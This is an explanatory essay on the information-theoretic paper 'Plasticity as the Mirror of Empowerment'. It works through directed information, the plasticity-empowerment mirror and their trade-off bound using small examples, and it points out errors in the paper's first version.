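# Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment: how much an agent is shaped by its world and how much it shapes it

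## What are plasticity and empowerment, and how can influence be measured in bits?

An agent is anything that takes in observations and puts out actions. Plasticity is how much an agent's observations shape its actions, and empowerment is how much its actions shape its later observations. Abel (2025) uses a caterpillar as an example in the blog post *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. The caterpillar has some plasticity if seeing a fire or a bird changes what it does next. It has empowerment if it can reach a new leaf by crawling, or turn into a butterfly and so have a wider range of experiences.

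The post accompanies a paper of the same name, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, by Abel, Bowling and colleagues. Fifteen of its sixteen authors work at Google DeepMind, and the other, Michael Bowling, is at the University of Alberta. They released the first version in May 2025, revised it in October and published it at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Empowerment had been defined mathematically twenty years earlier, and researchers had used it to explain how agents might act without any reward and how people explore. Plasticity had several meanings in different fields, most of them concerning brains or neural networks. The paper defines plasticity for any agent, in the same unit as empowerment, by extending an older measure of information flow to arbitrary windows of time. It then derives a limit on the sum of plasticity and empowerment.

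### Agents and environments as rules

An agent and an environment interact in rounds. In round 1 the agent emits an action, A1, and the environment returns an observation, O1. Round 2 brings A2 and O2, and so on. The actions come from one finite set and the observations from another, each with at least two members. The history is the sequence of actions and observations exchanged so far. An agent is a rule that gives a probability distribution over the next action for every history, and an environment is a rule that does the same for the next observation.

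Abel and colleagues add no reward, no goal and no assumption that the latest observation sums up everything relevant about the past. Their definition of an agent covers both a learning algorithm and a machine that always emits the same action. They let the action come first in each round for convenience and regard the choice as harmless, but this order is why the formulas below need two kinds of arrow.

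### What one coin reveals about another

Information theory measures uncertainty with entropy. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy H(X) is the average of −log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, since its flips are easier to guess, and a two-headed coin has 0. A symbol with k possible values can carry at most log₂ k bits, and it reaches that maximum when all values are equally likely.

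Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y | X) is the average entropy left in Y once X is known. Suppose Alice flips a fair coin and reports the result to Bob over a line that randomly reverses one report in ten. Bob has 1 bit of uncertainty about the flip before the report and 0.469 bits after it, so the report gives him 0.531 bits of information.

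If Bob instead flips the coin and Alice receives the report over the same line, the joint probabilities don't change, and the mutual information is still 0.531 bits. I(X; Y) always equals I(Y; X), so we can't tell from mutual information alone who influenced whom.

Keeping track of time does not by itself solve this problem. *Finite State Channels With and Without Feedback via Directed Information* (Permuter, 2008) considers an agent whose actions are independent fair coin flips, and a stream of messages that each repeat the agent's previous action. Over n rounds, the two streams share n − 1 bits of mutual information. The messages only copy earlier actions, but an observer might conclude from the shared information that they control the agent almost perfectly.

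### Giving information a direction

The engineer Hans Marko took up this problem in the 1960s. To distinguish the direction of information flow between two systems that affect each other, he defined one quantity for each direction, as described in his English account, *The Bidirectional Communication Theory* (Marko, 1973). He applied the theory to the behaviour of monkeys. In the monograph *Directed Information*, Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026) describe one pattern he identified as that of a "dictator", in which one animal generates more information of its own than its partner does and also passes more to the other.

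In 1990 the information theorist James Massey turned Marko's idea into the measure now in use, directed information. For two sequences X1, …, Xn and Y1, …, Yn, in which X moves first in each round, it is

I(X1:n → Y1:n) = the sum, for i from 1 to n, of I(X1:i ; Yi | Y1:i−1).

X1:i means the first i symbols of X, and the vertical bar means "given that one already knows". Each term in the sum measures how much information the X symbols up to step i add about Yi, beyond what the earlier Y symbols already provide. Ordinary mutual information breaks up into almost the same sum, but every term includes all of X1:n, even the X symbols that appeared after Yi. Directed information leaves those later symbols out. In Permuter's example, it correctly gives 0 bits from the messages to the actions.

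The flow in the other direction needs a small correction, because a Y symbol comes too late to affect the X symbol of its own round. This delayed directed information, which Abel and colleagues write with a hooked arrow, is

I(Y1:n ↪ X1:n) = the sum, for i from 2 to n, of I(Y1:i−1 ; Xi | X1:i−1).

Together the two account for everything the sequences share. Massey and Massey (2005), in *Conservation of mutual and directed information*, gave the result that now goes by the name of the conservation law:

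the flow from X to Y and the delayed flow from Y back to X add up to exactly the mutual information between the two whole sequences.

The proof starts from the fact that mutual information equals the entropy of X plus the entropy of Y minus the entropy of the pair. Each entropy can be split into one term per symbol, with the pair's symbols taken in the order X1, Y1, X2, Y2 and so on. For each Xi, the subtraction leaves the amount by which earlier Y symbols reduce the uncertainty about Xi that remains once the earlier X symbols are known. These amounts add up to the delayed flow. For each Yi, it leaves the amount by which X1 to Xi reduce the uncertainty about Yi that remains once the earlier Y symbols are known, and these add up to the undelayed flow.

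### Two rounds, worked through

In a simple example, an agent and an environment exchange one-bit signals for two rounds. The first action A1 and the first observation O1 are independent fair coin flips. In the second round, the agent copies what it saw, so A2 = O1, and the environment then copies the agent, so O2 = A2.

The flow from actions to observations has two terms. In round 1, I(A1; O1) is 0 because the coins are independent. In round 2, I(A1, A2; O2 | O1) is also 0, because O2 equals A2, which equals O1, so the actions add nothing to what O1 already reveals about O2. The delayed flow from observations to actions has a single term, I(O1; A2 | A1). It is 1 bit, because both values of A2 are equally likely given A1 alone, and O1 determines which one occurs. The mutual information between the pair of actions and the pair of observations is also 1 bit, because they share only the value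 of O1. The two flows add up to this total, 0 + 1 = 1, as the law requires.

The value is zero because directed information measures what the actions add to a prediction of the observations while the agent and the environment run as they are, and an agent that only passes on what it has just seen adds nothing. The environment does copy the agent's second action, so if an experimenter flipped A2, O2 would flip too, but directed information does not measure the effect of such an intervention. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), is reluctant to treat such measures as an account of causation for this sort of reason, though he allows that later work linking them to causal models has made him less confident in that view. Abel likewise describes the conservation law as close to causal ideas but weaker than a full causal language.

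It helps to vary how the agent chooses A2, keeping A1 and O1 as independent coins and O2 as a copy of A2.

| How the agent chooses A2 | Actions → observations | Observations ↪ actions | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies O1 exactly | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Copies O1, but errs one time in ten | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits | 1 bit |
| Flips a fresh coin | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The total never moves, while the split runs from one extreme to the other. In the middle row the agent's occasional errors are news that O1 could not have supplied. They reappear in O2, and so they count as flow from the agent to its observations. (Errors of this kind are hardly what most people would call control, but the measure makes no distinction between a purposeful surprise and a random one.)

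The echo example shows why exactly one arrow must carry a delay. Suppose there is a single round, A1 is a fair coin, and O1 = A1. The mutual information is 1 bit, all of it flowing from the action to the observation. With two undelayed arrows, I(A1 → O1) and I(O1 → A1) are both 1 bit, so the same bit is counted twice, once in the wrong direction. Tsur and colleagues show that, in general, the sum of two undelayed flows exceeds the mutual information by the instantaneous information, which is what the two symbols of the same round share beyond what the past explains. If both arrows carry a delay, that part is left out, and the echo scores 0 in both directions. Shalizi points out that Marko's quantities include only strictly earlier symbols, whereas Massey also included the source symbol X from the same step. Massey's version fits an agent whose observation responds to the action it just took.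 According to Hadi's (2026) write-up, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, when a listener at a talk in March 2026 asked about the two arrow symbols, Abel called it a fencepost issue, since one signal has to go first.

### From action scripts to reacting agents

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, at the University of Hertfordshire, wanted a general account of what an organism should seek when it has no particular task. Designers of adaptive systems usually write a separate utility function for each problem. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), the group proposed empowerment as a single utility function for all problems, summed up as "keep your options open". They noted that having more available moves is generally an advantage in the board game Othello, and that high-ranking chimpanzees have more choice of mates.

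Their definition treats the world as a communication channel from the agent to itself. The agent commits to a sequence of n actions, the world runs its course, and the agent's sensor takes a reading at the end. The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information that any distribution over its inputs can achieve, and n-step empowerment is the capacity of this one:

the maximum, over all probability distributions of action sequences, of I(A1:n ; On).

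Their simplest case is an agent on an endless grid that can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions, and whose sensor reports its position. Since nothing is random, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach: log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, for one step, and log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits, for five. Adding a box that the agent can push raises the five-step capacity to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent can now change the box's position as well as its own. This gain disappears if the sensor does not report the box, because only influence that returns to the agent's own sensors counts.

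This definition can use plain mutual information even though that measure has no direction. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv explain in *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, that capacity assumes complete control over the input. The agent chooses its action sequence freely, without consulting its sensor as it goes, so no information can flow from the observations back into the actions. Any information the two share must therefore have flowed from the actions to the observations.

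The drawback is that the agent cannot react. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, describe the sequences as fixed scripts that the agent follows regardless of what happens. In a noisy world, where a gust may push the agent off course halfway through, measuring control with fixed scripts is likely to understate the control the agent would have if it could respond.

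Simply admitting agents that react, while keeping mutual information, would go wrong in the opposite direction. Imagine a world whose observations are coin flips that no action affects, and an agent that copies each flip one round later. Its actions and observations share a great deal of information, yet it has no influence at all. Capdepuy (2011), in a doctoral thesis from the same university, made the necessary change in a section that he tells readers they may safely skip. He let each action depend on the observations so far, and replaced mutual information with Massey's directed information:

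the maximum, over a chosen set of agents, of I(A1:n → O1:n).

Capdepuy's version also counts every observation along the way, whereas the 2005 formula counts only the last. Klyubin and colleagues had noted, however, that the whole sequence of readings could be used instead. Abel and colleagues start from Capdepuy's view, but Tiomkin and colleagues argue that empowerment with feedback does not simply reduce to the standard capacity of a channel with feedback, and they build a different definition.

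Both formulas contain a maximum, so they describe what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. Capdepuy called this a potential quantity. An agent's actual empowerment is the directed information computed without the maximum, for that agent in a particular environment. A person who could walk anywhere but sits still all day has high potential empowerment but low actual empowerment.

### Older meanings of plasticity

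The word plasticity has a longer history, and its meaning has varied. Abel traces it to William James, who in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) described a structure "weak enough to yield to an influence" but strong enough not to give way all at once. James's definition includes some resistance to change, which a count of incoming bits doesn't capture. Twenty years later, in a book on ants, the biologist William Morton Wheeler wrote of "the power of an organism to adapt action", which is much closer to the 2025 paper's meaning.

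Neuroscientists usually use "plasticity" to mean synaptic plasticity, the capacity of neural activity to modify the circuits that produce it, and they study it as a basis of memory. Researchers also study the related stability–plasticity dilemma, the problem of how a system can stay open to new events without losing what it has already learned. In machine learning, the word now comes up mostly in discussions of loss of plasticity, in which neural networks become less able to learn new things after long training on changing data.

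In most of these uses, plasticity means change inside the system, in its synapses or weights. Abel and colleagues define it by behaviour alone, as the influence of observations on actions. By that definition, a network whose weights shift with every input but whose output never changes has no plasticity.

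## How does the paper define plasticity, and in what sense is it a mirror?

Directed information compares two sequences of equal length that both begin at step 1. This is a poor fit for plasticity, because an agent might be more plastic in one period than in another. Abel and colleagues note that the common idea of an agent losing its plasticity depends on being able to measure it at different times. The observations and actions being compared may also span different lengths of time, as when we ask how a week of observations affected a single action a month later. The paper therefore extends directed information to any pair of windows, and uses this generalized directed information (GDI) to define plasticity.

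### Flow between two windows

A window [a:b] is the stretch of steps from a to b, both included. If X moves first in each round, the GDI from X in one window to Y in another is

I(Xa:b → Yc:d) = the sum, for i from max(a, c) to d, of I(Xa:min(b, i) ; Yi | X1:a−1, Y1:i−1).

Abel and colleagues give the example of the flow from X3, X4 and X5 to the symbols Y2 to Y20. The sum starts at i = 3 because Y2 appears before any of the three X symbols and so can't depend on them. The first term is the information that X3 adds about Y3 for someone who already knows X1, X2, Y1 and Y2. The next term measures what X3 and X4 together add about Y4, and from Y5 onward the terms include all three X symbols. Every term is conditional on X1, X2 and all earlier Y symbols, including Y1, which is outside the Y window.

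This conditioning excludes matches between the two windows that come from an earlier event. Hadi reports that Abel explained it with a colour. If X1 is blue and turns everything after it blue, the two windows will match even if neither affects the other. Or suppose X1 is a fair coin flip that X2 and Y2 both copy, while Y1 is always 0. X2 and Y2 then share 1 bit of mutual information. But once X1 is known, X2 gives no further information about Y2, so the flow from X2 to Y2 is 0.

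If both windows are [1:n], the formula reduces to Massey's directed information. If the source window starts after the target window has ended, the sum has no terms and the flow is zero, so later events can't influence earlier ones. If either window is split in two, the flows for the parts add up to the total. Splitting the target window divides the terms of the sum into two groups. Splitting the source window works because the flow from the later part is conditional on the earlier part, so no information is counted twice. In the coin example, the flow from X1 and X2 together to Y2 is 1 bit, all of it from X1. Without the conditioning, X1 and X2 would each contribute 1 bit, and the total would be too high.

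In the appendix to the paper's first version, Abel and colleagues also state a data-processing inequality for the GDI, but it doesn't hold. Under the inequality for ordinary mutual information, a variable Z made from Y alone can't reveal more about X than Y does. They extend this to flows, claiming that if each Zi is independent of X1:i once Yi is known, the flow from X to Z is no larger than the flow from X to Y.

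For a counterexample, let B be a fair coin flip, and let X = (0, B), Y = (B, B) and Z = (0, B). The condition holds because Z1 is constant and Z2 equals Y2. The flow from X to Y is 0 bits, because X1 is constant and Y1 already determines Y2. The flow from X to Z is 1 bit, because Z1 carries no information about B and X2 then determines Z2. The counterexample works because of feedback, since X2 copies Y1. The first step of the printed proof drops the conditioning on earlier symbols, so the proof doesn't account for this feedback.

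X and Y here are the copying agent and echoing environment of the earlier two-round example, with the first action fixed at 0. An experimenter who lost the first observation would calculate 1 bit of empowerment, although the complete record gives 0. The paper's proofs about plasticity don't use this inequality, but anyone who estimates the flows from incomplete records can get a value that is too high.

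### Requirements and a definition

Abel and colleagues want a definition of plasticity that is mathematically precise, needs little extra machinery, and assumes nothing special about the agent or the environment. It should work for any window of time, and for one environment, a set of them, or all of them. Plasticity should be a non-negative number. An agent that always does the same thing, whatever it observes, should score zero, and other agents should score in proportion to how much their observations influence them.

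Definition 4.1 applies the GDI to these requirements. The plasticity of an agent relative to a set of environments, from observations in [a:b] to actions in [c:d], is

the maximum, over all environments in the set, of I(Oa:b → Ac:d).

If the set contains only one environment, the maximum is the agent's actual plasticity in that environment. With a larger set, the maximum is the agent's potential plasticity, the most it could have in any environment in the set.

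The paper writes this definition with the plain arrow and says the hooked, delayed arrow, which counts only observations from earlier rounds, can be used where needed. It is needed when the agent acts first in each round, because the plain arrow would then count an observation that only echoes the agent's own coin flip as plasticity. All the results below require the hooked arrow.

By Lemma 4.2, plasticity in a given environment is positive exactly when some observation reduces the uncertainty about some action. There must be a step i in the action window, later than a, for which

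H(Ai | O1:a−1, A1:i−1) > H(Ai | O1:min(b, i−1), A1:i−1).

The left side is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows the earlier actions and the observations from before the window. The right side is the uncertainty that remains once that person has also seen the observations in the window so far. The difference is one term of the GDI. Since no term can be negative, the sum is positive exactly when at least one term is positive.

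Theorem 4.3 shows that plasticity is never negative and can't fall when the set of environments grows, since the maximum is then taken over more candidates. An agent has zero plasticity in every environment if it follows a fixed script, if its actions depend only on its past actions or on the number of steps elapsed, or if it draws every action from the same distribution. (The appendix at one point uses "closed-loop" for the scripted agents, where the main text correctly uses "open-loop".) A deterministic agent can still be plastic. The proof uses one that plays a certain action after a particular observation and a different action after any other, in an environment that draws its observations at random.

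That agent will react in the same way forever, so its plasticity can't come from learning. Hadi reports a similar point from the discussion of Abel's talk: an agent that picks its action based on the current observation has some plasticity even if its policy never changes. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, searched for the most plastic agent in a small world with two states and two actions. The agent they found always takes action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1, and it reaches about 0.92 bits of plasticity, where two actions allow at most 1 bit. They also proved that, in their step-by-step version of the problem, some deterministic rule always achieves the maximum plasticity.

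Plasticity in this sense is closer to responsiveness than to learning, since an agent that follows a fixed table of reflexes can have nearly the maximum plasticity its number of actions allows. Separating learning from reflex would require measuring the flow of information into the agent's policy or internal state instead of its actions.

### Swapping actions and observations

For empowerment, Definition 4.4 uses the same quantity in the other direction. The empowerment of a set of agents in an environment is

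the maximum, over all agents in the set, of I(Aa:b → Oc:d).

The mirror is Proposition 4.6, which concerns a single agent in a single environment. Both are rules that map histories to distributions over the next symbol, so swapping the names "action" and "observation" turns each into the other. The agent's empowerment is the flow from actions to observations. Since these are the environment's inputs and outputs, the same flow is the environment's plasticity. By the same reasoning, the agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment. The delay stays with whichever of the two moves second.

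Abel and colleagues present the mirror as a direct consequence of their definitions. It depends on their decision to measure plasticity with the same quantity as empowerment. If they had defined plasticity as change in an agent's synapses or weights, there would be no mirror, because an environment need not have anything that corresponds to weights. Under their definition, any result about one quantity gives a result about the other. For example, an environment that ignores its inputs has zero plasticity, so every agent in it has zero empowerment, however capable the agent may be elsewhere.

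They illustrate the mirror with two poker players, Alice and Bob, each of whom is the other's environment. Alice's bets are Bob's observations, so her empowerment is his plasticity, and the reverse. A player with more chips has more possible bets, so more chips for Alice mean more empowerment for her and more room for Bob to be plastic. A choice between two bets can carry at most 1 bit, for instance, and a choice among eight at most 3. These are potential quantities, however. If Alice has a mountain of chips but makes the same bet every time, her actual empowerment is zero, and so is Bob's actual plasticity. (The example leaves out the cards, which neither player chooses.)

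The definitions also differ in what they maximize over. Potential plasticity is the maximum over environments for a fixed agent, so it describes the agent, whereas potential empowerment is the maximum over agents for a fixed environment, so it describes a situation and the means of acting in it. Abel and colleagues remark that a car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, which is true whoever is driving. They suggest taking the maximum only over the agents that a given robot body or computing budget allows.

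"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" presents Definition 4.4 as covering the older definitions of empowerment as special cases. With both windows set to [1:n], it gives Capdepuy's definition. In the first version of the paper, Proposition 4.5 also states that it gives the 2005 definition of Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv if the agents follow scripts, but the proof doesn't establish this. A scripted agent's actions don't depend on its observations, so the information flowing from actions to observations equals I(A1:n ; O1:n). The 2005 formula uses only the last observation, I(A1:n ; On). For example, if signals are binary, O1 = A1 and O2 is constant, Definition 4.4 gives 1 bit over two rounds and the 2005 formula gives 0.

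Narrowing the observation window to the last step doesn't make the claim true, because the GDI still conditions on earlier observations. If O1 and O2 both copy A1, the 2005 formula gives 1 bit, but the GDI from the actions to O2 is 0 because O1 already determines O2. The proof does recover the variant that uses the sensor's whole sequence of readings, which Klyubin and colleagues also allowed.

### Worlds and agents without chance

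Suppose a machine has two buttons, and the red one always delivers food while the blue one never does. An agent presses one at random, presses it again if food comes out, and otherwise switches. Its plasticity is 0, even though most people would say it adapts to what it finds. The first press determines whether food appears, so an observer who knows which button was pressed learns nothing more from the food. The same holds for any agent in a deterministic environment, where the history so far fixes the next observation.

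Now let a hidden coin flip decide in advance which button works. The agent follows the same rule, but we can no longer predict its next press from its first press alone. We also need to know whether it got food, so its plasticity is now 1 bit. Definition 4.1 measures the flow within one machine at a time, so taking the maximum over a set that contains a machine where red works and a machine where blue works would still give 0, because the flow in each machine is 0.

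Abel and colleagues concede that the result on deterministic environments may look puzzling. They explain that such an environment could not have turned out otherwise, so the agent has no alternative courses of events to react to. To address this, they suggest measuring how observations influence the agent's beliefs or memories. An agent that can remember only five observations can't recall its whole past at step seven, so the environment may appear random to it.

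This could work if the probabilities describe what the agent can infer from its limited memory. If they describe what actually happens, it fails whenever the agent is deterministic too, because the entire history, including the agent's memory, is then fixed in advance, so every entropy is zero.

The mirror implies that a deterministic agent has zero actual empowerment in every environment, because its observations determine its actions. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position therefore has zero actual empowerment, even if it wins every game. The potential empowerment of a player at that board may be large, but it is just as large for a program that moves at random, so neither actual nor potential empowerment reflects the program's skill.

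The same pattern appears in the results of Lucas and Precup. Their most plastic agent, which was deterministic, had 0 bits of empowerment. The agent with the most actual empowerment in the same world chose by a fair coin flip in one state and with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 in the other. They also tested an agent that sought plasticity in a grid with two rooms. In one room the agent could move as it liked, and in the other every action led to a random cell. The agent headed for the random room, where there was always something new to react to.

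### Information and causes

If an experimenter secretly withheld the food from the first button machine, the agent would switch buttons. An interventionist account of causation defines influence by the effects of such changes, so on that account the food influences the agent, even though the agent's plasticity is 0. Over a complete exchange, an agent that ignores its observations always scores 0, so a positive score means that the agent responds to what it observes. However, an agent that responds to its observations can also score 0, as this one does.

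With shorter windows, the GDI can also attribute influence to the wrong observation. Suppose a sign shows the result of a hidden coin flip at step 1 and again at step 2. The agent ignores the first display, plays 0 twice, and then copies the second display at step 3. The flow from O1 to A3 is 1 bit, but the flow from O2 to A3 is 0 because O2 adds no information once O1 is known. Conditioning on the past removed a false match in the colour example, but here it attributes all the influence to the display the agent ignored.

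Hadi reports that Mandana Samiei asked Abel whether a difference between an agent's plasticity and its empowerment could reveal the direction of causation. Abel answered that it might show which of two systems influences the other more, but that the informational and causal accounts can differ when one conditions on the past. His co-author Jonathan Richens has been thinking about a more explicitly causal version. Abel also mentioned a family of strictly causal definitions of empowerment that the GDI may not fully capture.

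Abel and colleagues suggest that interventions could supply the set of environments for Definition 4.1. Each change an experimenter might make, such as shuffling the labels in a training set, would produce another environment. But the maximum is just the largest flow within any one of these environments. As with the two button machines, it doesn't measure how the agent's behavior differs between environments.

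### Which systems count as agents?

In the first version of the paper, Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs counts as an agent exactly when its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. Because plasticity and empowerment mirror each other, whenever an agent meets this condition, its environment does too. This is the right result for Alice and Bob, who are both agents. In the earlier two-round example, the agent that copies with occasional errors qualifies, with 0.531 bits of plasticity and 0.469 bits of empowerment. Its environment therefore qualifies too, which is hard to accept because it only flips a coin and then repeats the action it receives.

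The criterion also excludes systems that many people would include. The deterministic chess program fails it, but could pass against an unpredictable opponent if it sometimes played a random move. Potential empowerment wouldn't solve the problem, since it is the same for every program that could take its place.

In the introduction to the NeurIPS version, Abel and colleagues make the weaker claim that a system entirely without either capacity is "likely lacking agency altogether". This makes both capacities probably necessary for agency but not necessarily sufficient, so the echoing environment no longer automatically counts as an agent. The chess program remains a problem if the claim is about the capacities a system actually has.

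Three months before the first version of the paper, the same sixteen people described agency differently, as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*). Having a goal might distinguish the chess program from the echo, but neither plasticity nor empowerment is defined in terms of goals. According to Hadi, Abel regards plasticity and empowerment as parts of an account of agency that still leaves out goals, intentions and internal models.

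## Why can an agent not have the most of both at once?

The mirror relates an agent to its environment, but it doesn't relate the agent's plasticity to its own empowerment. Theorem 4.8 does, and Abel and colleagues call it their main result in the NeurIPS version. For any agent, any environment and any pair of windows, the sum of the two quantities can't exceed a fixed number of bits. The proof uses little more than the conservation law and a count of symbols.

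### Splitting up the shared information

Take the actions in a window [a:b] and the observations in a window [c:d], with the agent acting first in each round. Empowerment is the flow from these actions to these observations. Plasticity is the delayed flow from the same observations back to the same actions. Theorem 3.5 extends the conservation law of Massey and Massey to such windows:

I(Aa:b ; Oc:d | A1:a−1, O1:c−1) = I(Aa:b → Oc:d) + I(Oc:d ↪ Aa:b).

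The left side is the information the two windows share, given the actions before the action window and the observations before the observation window.

Abel and colleagues prove the law by splitting the windows into the parts before, during and after their overlap. A shorter proof adds the symbols of both windows one at a time, in the order they occurred. Each new symbol increases the shared information by the amount it shares with the symbols already added from the other side, given the earlier symbols from its own side.

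Suppose the actions are A2 and A3 and the observations are O1 and O2. O1 comes first and adds nothing, because neither action has happened yet. A2 then adds I(O1; A2 | A1), O2 adds I(A2; O2 | A1, O1), and A3 adds I(O1, O2; A3 | A1, A2). Plasticity is the sum of the two terms added by the actions, and empowerment is the term added by O2. The same method works for any pair of windows, because each action and observation arrives exactly once.

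### From a sum to a limit

Knowing the observations can't remove more uncertainty about the actions than there was to begin with, so the shared information is at most the entropy of the actions. By the same reasoning it is at most the entropy of the observations. The action window contains b − a + 1 symbols, and each carries at most log₂|A| bits, where |A| is the number of possible actions. With |O| for the number of possible observations, this gives

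empowerment + plasticity ≤ m, where m is the smaller of (b − a + 1) log₂|A| and (d − c + 1) log₂|O|.

Over ten rounds, an agent with four possible actions and sixteen possible observations has a bound of 20 bits. Its actions can carry 20 bits and its observations 40, and the bound is the smaller of the two. More possible actions would therefore raise the bound, but better sensors would not.

The tradeoff is easier to see when both windows cover the whole exchange. The entropy of the actions then consists of the part that past observations account for, which is the plasticity, and the randomness left in each action once the entire history is known. Plasticity and empowerment together can't exceed the entropy of the actions, so empowerment can't exceed this leftover randomness. A deterministic agent has no such randomness, so it has no empowerment.

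The same argument applies to the observations. Plasticity can't exceed the randomness left in the observations once the earlier observations and the actions so far are known. If the agent's actions determine every observation, no randomness is left and its plasticity is zero.

### The bound as printed

In the first version of the paper, the formula in Theorem 4.8 is slightly different and has two errors. For actions in [a:b] and observations in [c:d], it gives m as the smaller of (b − a) log|O| and (d − c) log|A|.

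The first is the count of symbols. A window [a:b] includes both ends, so it holds b − a + 1 symbols. If an agent flips a coin and the environment echoes the result, 1 bit flows in a single round, yet the printed bound for a window of one round is 0.

The second problem is that the formula pairs each alphabet with the wrong window. For example, an agent might press one of eight keys in round 1, and the environment might then encode that key in three binary observations. If the agent picks the key at random, its empowerment from that one action to the three observations is 3 bits. The correct bound is also 3 bits, since that is the most that either one choice among eight or three binary observations can carry. If only the symbol count were corrected, the formula would give 1 bit. The swap probably comes from the proof, which puts the observations in [a:b] and the actions in [c:d], the reverse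 of the theorem's statement.

Neither error damages the argument. The conservation law and the entropy limits hold as before, and they lead to the corrected bound.

### Reaching the bound

An agent can reach this limit. Abel and colleagues construct an agent and environment for which plasticity equals m and empowerment is zero. The environment emits one fixed observation until the observation window opens, then picks uniformly at random from a set of observations as large as the set of actions. The agent plays a fixed action until the window opens, then responds to each observation with the matching action. Its actions are then as varied as possible and fully determined by the observations, which leaves no room for empowerment under the limit. Swapping the roles of agent and environment gives a pair for which empowerment equals m and plasticity is zero.

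"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" assumes that there are at least as many possible observations as actions, and that the observation window is at least as long as the action window and starts no later. Under these assumptions, an agent that copies its latest observation does not always reach the corrected bound. If both windows start in the same round, the first action comes before any observation in the window, so the agent has nothing to copy yet and its plasticity falls one symbol short. If the action window starts several rounds after the observation window, the latest observation may lie outside the observation window, so copying it is the wrong rule. An agent that instead stores the observations and replays them in order reaches the corrected bound whenever the action window starts at least one round after the observation window.

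Empowerment has no such shortfall when the windows start together, because an observation can respond to the action of its own round.

### A game of two rounds

The smallest case that shows all this is a two-round game with one-bit actions and observations. Both windows cover both rounds, so the corrected bound is 2 bits, whereas the printed bound would be 1 bit.

| Agent | Environment | Empowerment | Plasticity | Sum |
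|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin in each round | Echoes each action | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Flips a coin for A1, then plays A2 = O1 | Flips a coin for O1, then returns O2 = A1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Flips a coin for A1, then plays A2 = O1 | Flips a coin for O1, then returns O2 = A2 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the first row, each observation reveals a coin flip by the agent, so each round contributes 1 bit of empowerment. Plasticity could come only from the influence of O1 on A2, but A2 is a new coin flip that does not depend on O1, so plasticity is zero. The total is 2 bits, which exceeds the printed bound.

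The second row splits the same total equally between plasticity and empowerment. Given A1, the second action is still uncertain until we learn O1, so plasticity is 1 bit. Given O1, the second observation is still uncertain until we learn A1, so empowerment is also 1 bit. The agent influences the environment with its first action and responds to it with its second.

The third row is the copying pair from the start of the report. It has the same agent as the second row, but its environment repeats A2, which is already known from O1, instead of A1, which is new information. Moving this agent from the third row's environment to the second's therefore raises its empowerment from 0 to 1 bit, while its plasticity stays at 1 bit.

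No agent can have 2 bits of plasticity in this game, since only A2 comes after an observation. In the NeurIPS version, Abel and colleagues draw the possible combinations as a triangle, with plasticity on one axis, empowerment on the other, and a diagonal line joining the point m on each axis. No agent in this game can reach the corner of the triangle where plasticity exceeds 1 bit.

### The mouse in the corridor

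Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of n + 1 rooms, numbered 0 to n. Each room has a light and a lever, and the mouse sees only the light in the room it is in. It can pull the lever or move to a neighbouring room. In room i, a pull changes the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a hidden fair coin decides. The mouse therefore has no control over the light in the leftmost room and full control in the rightmost.

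"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" describes the leftmost room as maximizing plasticity and the rightmost as maximizing empowerment, with the rooms between them changing gradually from one to the other. These are the levels each room permits, and an agent may not reach them. A mouse that sits in the leftmost room and ignores the light receives plenty of new information, but its plasticity is zero because it never acts on that information.

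We can put numbers on the rooms by simplifying the example. Suppose the mouse stays in one room and chooses at each step whether the light should be on or off. With probability q its choice sets the light, and otherwise a fair coin does. Each step has one binary action and one binary observation, so the bound is 1 bit per step.

With q = 0.5, the light matches the mouse's choice three times in four, half the time because the choice counts and another quarter because the coin gives the same result. Knowing the choice still leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the light, the entropy of a 75/25 split. The light has at most 1 bit of entropy, when it is on half the time, so at most 0.19 bits per step can come from the mouse. A mouse that chooses by flipping a fair coin reaches this maximum.

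The remaining 0.81 bits are the room's own randomness, and plasticity can't exceed them. A mouse that always chooses the state it has just seen reaches this maximum from its second step on, because each of its choices then reveals how the previous light turned out. The same calculation for the two ends of the corridor gives:

| Probability that the choice counts | Most empowerment per step | Most plasticity per step |
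|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| q = 0.5 | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| q = 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The two maxima add up to 1 bit for every value of q, which fits the paper's description of the corridor as roughly a walk along the boundary of the trade-off. However, different mice reach them. In the middle room, the coin-flipping mouse has no plasticity and the copying mouse has no empowerment. A mouse that copies the light but errs one time in ten has 0.07 bits of empowerment and 0.41 bits of plasticity, well inside the boundary. The theorem doesn't rule out a single mouse that reaches both maxima at once, because their sum is exactly what the bound allows. The corridor mainly shows a trade-off between environments, in which a room that responds more closely to the mouse's actions gives it less new information.

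Abel and colleagues add a version in which the hidden coin's bias drifts. A mouse that stays in the rightmost room can never detect the drift, because the light there depends only on the lever. In the leftmost room, the light depends only on the coin, so the mouse can learn as much about the coin as the light reveals.

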